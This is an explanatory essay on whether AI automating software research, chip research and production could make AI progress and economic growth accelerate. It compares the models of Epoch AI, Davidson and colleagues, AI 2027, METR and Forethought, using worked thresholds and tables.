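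The penalty makes sense for building factories, but an existing production line can often make a better design without expanding. The penalty also looks too steep, because the world's AI computing power has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year while computation became cheaper. So the model probably understates what chip research can do in its early years. But its default ceilings allow chips to improve 100,000-fold from their 2025 level, which is more than most of the physical estimates.

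A more basic problem for comparing the two loops is that AI in *GATE* does no research. AI workers do ordinary jobs, output rises, and the planner can spend part of the extra output on better chips and algorithms. *GATE* therefore includes the economic feedback loop but not the technological one. Epoch AI argues that money is a reasonable measure of research input when AI may replace people. Users can also change the returns to research to approximate automation, but they have to choose how large that effect is.

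Even so, the economic loop is strong in the simulations. When Epoch AI announced the model in *GATE*, it reported that investment in computation could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time. Economic growth during automation was 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year. Even with modest returns to research, the world had enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. These results rest partly on the assumption that enough computation and innovation can automate any task.

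Epoch AI advises against reading these numbers as precise predictions, because at the default settings the planner immediately devotes 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI development. Unlike the planner, real investors don't know in advance that automation will succeed, and they can't direct the whole economy.

### A condition for explosive growth

In a review of the macroeconomics of AI, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate, because machines could then make more machines. This economic feedback doesn't require automated research, which would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

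In their 2026 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Davidson and colleagues combine the economic loop with automated research in several fields. They derive a condition for explosive growth:

fY + fS·rS + fH·rH + fA·rA/(1−α) > 1

Each f is the share of work done by AI: fY in producing goods and services, fS in software research, fH in hardware research, and fA in research on all other technology. Each r is the return to research in the corresponding field, and α is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital such as buildings and machines.

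One way to understand the condition is to suppose that effective compute doubles once, while the number of people stays the same, and to count how many further doublings eventually result. If AI does 60% of software research, doubling the AI labour raises total effort by 0.6 of a doubling (2^0.6, or about 1.5 times). With an r of 1, algorithms then improve by 0.6 of a doubling. If AI also does 10% of hardware research, effort there rises by 0.1 of a doubling, but an r of 5 turns this into 0.5 of a doubling of FLOP/$. The total is:

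0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.1

The original doubling has produced 1.1 more doublings, those produce 1.21 more, and so on, so growth can keep accelerating. Chip research supplies almost half of the feedback, although AI does only a tenth of that research.

The other two terms work through spending. More AI labour in production raises output, and if chip purchases grow as fast as output, computation rises too. Better general technology also raises output, and a richer economy builds more ordinary capital, which raises output again. Dividing by 1 − α accounts for this added capital. If α is one third, a 1% gain in general technology eventually raises output by 1.5%.

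If AI did all the work in production but no research, the total would be exactly 1. Growth could then continue at a high, steady rate, but it wouldn't explode. Any automated research would push the total above 1, the threshold for explosive growth. This fits Trammell and Korinek's view that automated research adds to a change that automated production could cause on its own.

Feedback also matters when the total is below 1. If AI does 30% of software research and 10% of hardware research, the total is 0.8. If an outside change, such as a permanent doubling of spending on chips, then doubles effective compute, feedback adds another 0.8 doublings, then 0.64, and so on. The sum is 1/(1 − 0.8), or five doublings including the first. This could take decades, however, because r measures the eventual effect of research.

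### Which automation crosses the threshold?

Davidson and colleagues give software research a weight of 1 and hardware research a weight of 5. With no automation elsewhere, AI would have to do about 100% of software research or about 20% of hardware research to reach the threshold. If AI did the same share of both, about 17% would be enough, because 1/(1 + 5) ≈ 0.17.

These thresholds are only as reliable as the estimates of the two returns. The first row of the table uses the paper's weights, and the other rows apply the same condition to estimates given earlier, in the evidence on returns. The hardware r of 3.5 applies if equipment stays fixed, and the 1.5 illustrates a period when research on AI chips grows quickly. The software r of 1.9 is the estimate for language models that uses published papers as the measure of research effort.

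| Software r | Hardware r | Threshold, software alone | Threshold, hardware alone | Threshold, same share of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 100% | 20% | 17% |
| 1 | 3.5 | 100% | 29% | 22% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 100% | 67% | 40% |
| 1.9 | 5 | 53% | 20% | 14% |
| 1.9 | 1.5 | 53% | 67% | 29% |

In the last row, software research needs less automation than hardware research. The five-to-one weighting therefore depends on past returns to chip research continuing to hold in the AI chip industry, which is the most doubtful part of the evidence on r.

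Small errors in the estimate of AI's share of hardware research can also change the answer. If AI does 60% of software research, automating 8% of hardware research is enough to reach the threshold at the paper's weights, so an estimate that is off by a few percentage points could fall on the wrong side of it. No chip company publishes this share. An error of the same size in AI's share of software research matters only a fifth as much.

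Davidson and colleagues also model the growth path in what they describe as a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In their main example, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in every other sector, and growth becomes explosive within six years. If AI instead does the same share of the work in every sector, explosive growth takes 16 years to begin at 15% automation and nine years at 20%.

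The six-year result depends on automation in the other sectors, even though software provides most of the total. With a weight of 1, fully automated software research brings the total to exactly 1, and growth explodes only above 1. Automating 5% of hardware research adds 0.25, automating 5% of production adds 0.05, and general technology adds a little more. Most of the margin above the threshold comes from the small amount of automation in hardware research.

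### Crossing the threshold and speeding up

The paper's simulations show that a field can be important for crossing the threshold and still contribute little in the first few years. Excluding general technology, the total is 1.30 in the six-year case and 1.40 when 20% of every sector is automated. Including general technology would widen the gap, since AI does more of that research in the second case. Despite its higher total, the second case takes three years longer.

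The research equation explains why. Consider one loop by itself, with a fixed number of people and a fixed budget for chips. Let AI do a share f of the research, and let g be the technology's growth rate. AI labour then grows at the rate g, so total research effort grows at f·g. The research equation gives:

dg/dt = (λf − β)·g²

If λf is greater than β, the growth rate rises and reaches infinity after 1/[(λf − β)·g] years, where g is its initial value. It doubles in half that time. The condition λf > β is the same as f × r > 1, but the time also depends on g and the size of λf − β.

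The next table uses a λ of 1 and current growth rates of 1.10 a year for software and 0.40 a year for FLOP/$, both continuously compounded. The r for software is set to 1.25, as in the Full Takeoff Model, because software would never accelerate by itself at an r of 1. The calculations are new and leave out delays and any one-time jump when AI first takes over the tasks.

| What AI does | f × r | Growth rate doubles after | Equation reaches infinity after |
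|---|---|---|---|
| All software research | 1.25 | 2.3 years | 4.5 years |
| 25% of hardware research | 1.25 | 25 years | 50 years |
| 50% of hardware research | 2.5 | 4.2 years | 8.3 years |
| All hardware research | 5 | 1.6 years | 3.1 years |

The first two rows are equally far above the threshold, but software accelerates 11 times as fast. When AI does a quarter of chip research, doubling FLOP/$ raises research effort by only 19%. That is enough to keep progress accelerating because the difficulty of improving chips rises so slowly, but it leaves little extra effort to speed up progress.

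In the last row, AI does all the work of chip research, and the same equation gives faster acceleration for hardware than for software. This is unrealistic before full automation, since much of the work happens in factories. The wait for new chips would also lengthen the times in all three hardware rows. With λ at 0.4 and the same returns, every time in the table would be two and a half times as long, so the order would not change.

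The weight of 5 matters more if the software loop starts quickly and then begins to fade. A modest amount of automated chip research could then keep the combined loop above the threshold, as long as the chip gains arrive before software progress slows too far. The weight doesn't mean that chip research will drive the first years of acceleration.

There is also little evidence on returns during a sudden change. Cunningham and colleagues (2026) list measuring returns away from steady growth as future work, and they have not yet estimated their acceleration condition with economic feedback included. Their model does not separate software research from hardware research.

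### Bottlenecks in the combined model

The simple condition assumes that AI labour stays useful however much of it there is. With bottlenecks, automating a fixed 20% of hardware research would no longer be enough to sustain acceleration. At Davidson's earlier substitution value, ρ = −0.5, unlimited AI labour on 20% of the tasks multiplies research effort by at most 1.95. With an r of 5, that would still eventually make chips about 28 times as good as they would otherwise have been, but acceleration would end.

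Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if task automation advances fast enough. AI therefore has to keep taking over the tasks that slow the rest, rather than stop after automating 17% or 20% of research.

The ceiling formula for partial automation gives a rough idea of how fast that has to be. Suppose AI labour is so plentiful that only the human tasks limit research. At ρ = −0.5, research effort is then inversely proportional to the cube of the human share, so the human share has to fall by about 21% to double effort.

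At an r of 1, the software loop sustains itself if each doubling of effective compute leads to a doubling of software research effort. This requires AI to take over about 21% of the remaining human software tasks with each doubling of effective compute. Hardware research, at an r of 5, needs only a fifth of a doubling of effort, so AI has to take over about 4.5% of the remaining human tasks. If both loops operate together and automation advances equally in each, AI has to take over 3.8%.

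Suppose automation rises evenly from 20% to 100% of tasks over a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute, the gap in Davidson's best guess. That is about 13.3 doublings, so each doubling automates another 6% of all tasks. At the start, this is 7.5% of the tasks people still do, which is fast enough for hardware alone but much too slow for software alone. The rate would reach the 21% that software requires only once AI did about 70% of software research.

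This calculation makes hardware look less vulnerable to bottlenecks, but it assumes that AI takes over chip research as steadily as software research. AI might take over circuit design at that pace, but probably not process development, which requires slow factory tests. If AI ran out of chip research tasks to take over, the remaining human and physical work would become the new limit on progress. The high return to hardware research could then raise the level at which progress stopped accelerating, but could not keep it accelerating.

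## Why do many recent models include only the software loop?

Many forecasts of AI progress published since 2025 include AI's effect on software research but not its effect on chips. Their developers expect AI to automate software research first and better chips to arrive too late to matter. Leaving out chips is reasonable when forecasting a burst of progress that lasts about a year, but it can change a forecast over several years a lot. A model without a hardware loop also can't show that the software loop is stronger.

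### What the models assume about chips

The best-known example is part of AI 2027, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon build superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than the best people at every cognitive task. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimate how long it would take to get there from a superhuman coder, an AI that can do the work of an AI company's best programmers, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. For each step, they estimate how long human researchers would need with a fixed supply of hardware, and how much AI would speed up that work.

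| Milestone | Speed-up of software research | Time to next milestone, people only | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 4 years | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 times | – | April 2028 |

The human-only times add up to 118 years, which the speed-ups reduce to about 13 months. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that superhuman coders, the first milestone, would make coding about 100 times as fast but software research only five times as fast, because people would still have to choose experiments and wait for the results.

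Computing power is constant in that forecast but grows in another part of AI 2027. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expects the world's stock of AI computing power to grow 2.25-fold a year, with chips becoming 1.35 times as efficient and production growing 1.65-fold. Dean also expects AI to do some chip research, but only enough to make the average chip produced in 2027 about 2.4 times as efficient as Nvidia's H100, rather than 2.2 times. This 9% gain is an assumption, made partly because Dean expects companies to direct most of their automated research elsewhere.

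The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has since replaced that forecast with a larger simulation, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). It covers the automation of coding, then of research judgement, and then the period when AI improves itself without people. Computing power and the number of human researchers follow paths that the forecasters set in advance. A 2026 update added an estimate of how company revenue rises with AI capability, as another way to predict when AI will automate coding, but the extra revenue doesn't buy more chips in the model.

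METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduces the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to eight. In the simpler model, computing power also follows a fixed path, growing 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that.

| Forecast | Period covered | Computing power | AI's effect on chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Superhuman coder to superintelligence | Constant | None |
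| Dean | 2025 to 2027 | Grows 2.25-fold a year | 9% gain, set by hand |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 and 2026 | Present day to superintelligence | Fixed path | None, but forecasters adjust the results |
| METR | Partial automation, up to 99% | Fixed path | None |
| Davidson and Houlden | After full automation | Constant | None |
| Chan and colleagues | After full automation | Roughly constant | None |

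Only Dean separates better chips from higher chip production. The other models combine chip research, chip production and spending into a single number that AI can't change.

A fixed path for AI computing power can soon be wrong. The world's total has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, much faster than Dean expected. Most of that growth came from spending, and AI's commercial success probably helped attract the money. This would be an early form of the economic feedback loop that a fixed path leaves out.

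### Why modellers leave out the hardware loop

Many recent models include only the software loop mainly because better chips take time to arrive in quantity, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland expect developers to apply better algorithms "almost immediately". Chan and colleagues add that AI is rapidly getting better at AI research, so they expect it to contribute to software soon. The software loop can also run inside one company, so a model of it needs no assumptions about how quickly Nvidia or TSMC would adopt AI.

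Some of these modellers are also asking the narrower question of whether AI progress could accelerate without better chips, and holding chips constant is the right way to answer it. The answer matters for policy because, as Forethought explains, a company that needed only its existing chips and algorithms could pull far ahead of everyone else.

But "almost immediately" overstates the speed of software progress, because developers need training runs before they can use new algorithms. When the AI Futures Project began to simulate these runs in 2026, its forecast path to superintelligence became somewhat slower.

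Dean expects companies to direct their automated research at things other than chips, but this is less certain because it depends on their choices. They may put more effort into chips as the easy software gains run out, and OpenAI has already used its own models to help design its Jalapeño chip.

### What Davidson and Houlden find

Davidson and Houlden begin their simulation when AI can do all AI research. They assume a company replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times as much thinking. Experiments still need chips, so they expect software progress to start at only 2 to 32 times its 2020–2024 pace, with a median of 8. Whether progress then accelerates or slows depends on r, which they put between 0.4 and 3.6.

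The table shows how often Davidson and Houlden's simulations compressed several years of AI progress into a short period. A year of progress means the combined gains from software and computing power in a recent year. They attribute half of those gains to software, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvement.

| Amount of progress | Chance of fitting into one year | Chance of fitting into four months |
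|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 57% | 41% |
| 10 years or more | 18% | 12% |

The one-year figures are close to what the assumed initial speed-up would give by itself. Six years of software progress in one year requires an average speed-up of 6, and about 60% of the assumed distribution is above that. Ten years of total progress requires a speed-up of 20, and about 17% of the distribution is above that. Acceleration in some simulations and slowing in others seem to roughly cancel out.

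The feedback loop matters more over four months. Three years of progress in that time requires software to improve 18 times as fast as it used to. Only about 21% of the simulations start at that speed, but 41% achieve it, so many must accelerate along the way. The median case accelerates very little, because with an r of 1.2, software would have to double about 20 times before its pace of improvement doubled, and r falls below 1 before then.

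Another version of the simulation starts before full automation. Over five years, computing power grows 4,096-fold and AI's boost to software research rises from 10% to its full value. The chance of making ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%, but Davidson and Houlden think this is because they also used a higher r and a more distant ceiling. This version has no hardware loop either, because the growth in computing power is fixed in advance.

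Their model is less aggressive than AI 2027. They calculate that it gives roughly a 20% chance of progress faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecast.

### Which claims about software are results?

If these estimates of r and the initial speed-up are about right, software research could compress several years of progress into one without better chips, though the estimates are uncertain. The AI Futures Project reports that software supplies most of the progress towards general AI in most of its simulations. This compares software with the growth in computing power that the forecasters expected anyway, so it doesn't show how much chips would improve if AI did chip research too.

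These models assume that AI will have little effect on chips in the early years. The modellers have good evidence that chips take longer to improve than software, and some evidence that AI does less of the work in chip research. But they made this assumption before running the simulations, so the results can't add to the evidence for it.

Davidson and Houlden call constant computing power a conservative assumption. This is true of the total speed of progress, because more or better chips would increase it, but not of software's share of the acceleration, which the assumption fixes at 100%.

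The software loop also looked weaker before full automation once the AI Futures Project modelled it more carefully. With median settings, the old model predicted the first superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one predicted it in December 2031. About two years of this delay came from a smaller estimated effect of AI on research. The old model had ignored the rising difficulty of software research, and a bug had exaggerated AI's early contribution. About one more year came from including the computing power that experiments need, and another from expecting slower growth in computing power and staff. The forecast was therefore about as sensitive to computing power and staff as to the effect of automation.

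### When does leaving out chips matter?

The hardware loop matters little over a single year. If half of recent progress came from growing computing power, another year of such growth would directly add about half a year of progress. Better FLOP/$ accounts for only about a quarter of that growth. Even if AI instantly doubled the rate at which FLOP/$ improves, that would add roughly an eighth of a year of progress, which is small next to three or ten years.

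Assuming constant computing power produces strange results over longer periods. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median date for superintelligence is April 2028, but their 80% range extends from June 2027 to after 2100. In the slowest simulations, AI companies spend more than 70 years with the computing power of 2027. Very slow progress is less likely in the later AI Futures Model because computing power can grow.

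The AI Futures Project's 2025 model has no hardware loop, so its developers correct for one by hand. Eli Lifland's simulations gave a 26% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within one year and a 43% chance within three. He raised these to 30% and 60%. One of his main reasons was that AI might automate chip research, chip production and the wider economy, which he thought might make a substantial difference within a year. Another was that he expected companies to move towards research that needs less computing power.

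In the 2026 update, Brendan Halstead forecast the time between automated coding and AI that at least matches top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. He wrote that including automated chip research and faster chip production would make periods of five years or more "quite unlikely". To correct for leaving these out, he capped each simulation at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal probability. This rule has a 50% chance of shortening a simulation that originally took eight years and a 25% chance of shortening one that took three years, and it never shortens one that took 18 months. The limits are guesses, but they make the correction large only for simulations long enough for chips to improve.

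Partial automation could last long enough for the hardware loop to matter. METR's model starts in January 2026 with AI able to do between 25% and 50% of AI research tasks, and the median simulation reaches 99% in 2032. In six years, engineers could use AI to help design a chip, install it in data centres, and use the AI that runs on it to help design another.

METR's equation for research output shows how much depends on the chips. With the middle values of its ranges, it is roughly:

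research output = [human labour / (1 − share automated)]^0.21 × computing power^0.69

Raising the automated share from 37.5% to 90% multiplies research output by about 1.5, while three years of 2.6-fold annual growth in computing power multiplies it by about seven. METR also finds that growth in computing power contributes more to research output than growth in labour does.

If AI-assisted chip research doubled computing power, output would rise another 1.6-fold, slightly more than the gain from all that automation. In the earlier calculation with an r of 5 for hardware, a lasting doubling of chip research effort would take about four years to double FLOP/$, including the delay, which is within the period METR's model covers. AI is probably far from doubling chip research effort today, so the gain the model omits may be much smaller, but the model cannot estimate it.

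### Forethought's three loops

Forethought considers what might happen if the software loop were not enough without chip research or chip production. Its *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives rough probabilities that each loop would sustain accelerating progress after AI had taken over all the work in that loop.

| Loop | Estimated r | Chance that it is enough alone | Chance with the loops above it |
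|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | about 1.2 | 50% | – |
| Chip research | about 4 | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | above 1 | 80% | 90% |

For chip research, Forethought lowers the historical r from about 5 to 3 so that it counts only thinking, then doubles it to 6 because better chips let developers train more capable AI as well as run more copies. It then lowers r to 4 because easy discoveries will run out, and expects a further reduction as current chip technology approaches its limits. The 65% probability of acceleration reflects a lot of doubt about these adjustments, since a firm estimate of 4 would make the probability much higher.

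Chip production has the highest probability because robots could build more robots and factories. Twice as many robots could build about twice as much, as long as raw materials didn't run short. Any improvement in the robots would then push r above 1.

Forethought combines the loops by adding their values of r. If the probabilities for software and chip research were independent, the chance that at least one was enough on its own would be 82.5%. Forethought's combined estimate is 75% because the same problem could weaken both. For example, greater intelligence might not help much with research that depends on slow experiments.

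These probabilities are for full automation, and they leave out regulation and other human decisions that could slow progress. They are also about whether progress would accelerate, not how soon. If AI did only half of software research and half of chip research, software would contribute 0.6 to the condition for explosive growth and chips would contribute 2. But AI will probably reach the halfway point in software well before it does in chips.

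Forethought describes three ways progress could unfold after automation. In its rapid scenario, software efficiency improves at least a million-fold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips and building factories. A software-only model would be most useful in this scenario, because the first large burst of progress comes from software.

In the bumpy scenario, software improves about a thousandfold before its gains slow, and AI progress accelerates again only after better chips and new factories arrive. A software-only model could predict the first acceleration but not the second.

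In the gradual scenario, software and chip research together are too weak to sustain acceleration. Progress starts at about the 2020–2024 pace and speeds up as robots expand chip production, eventually becoming extremely fast. A model with constant computing power would instead predict that progress fades.
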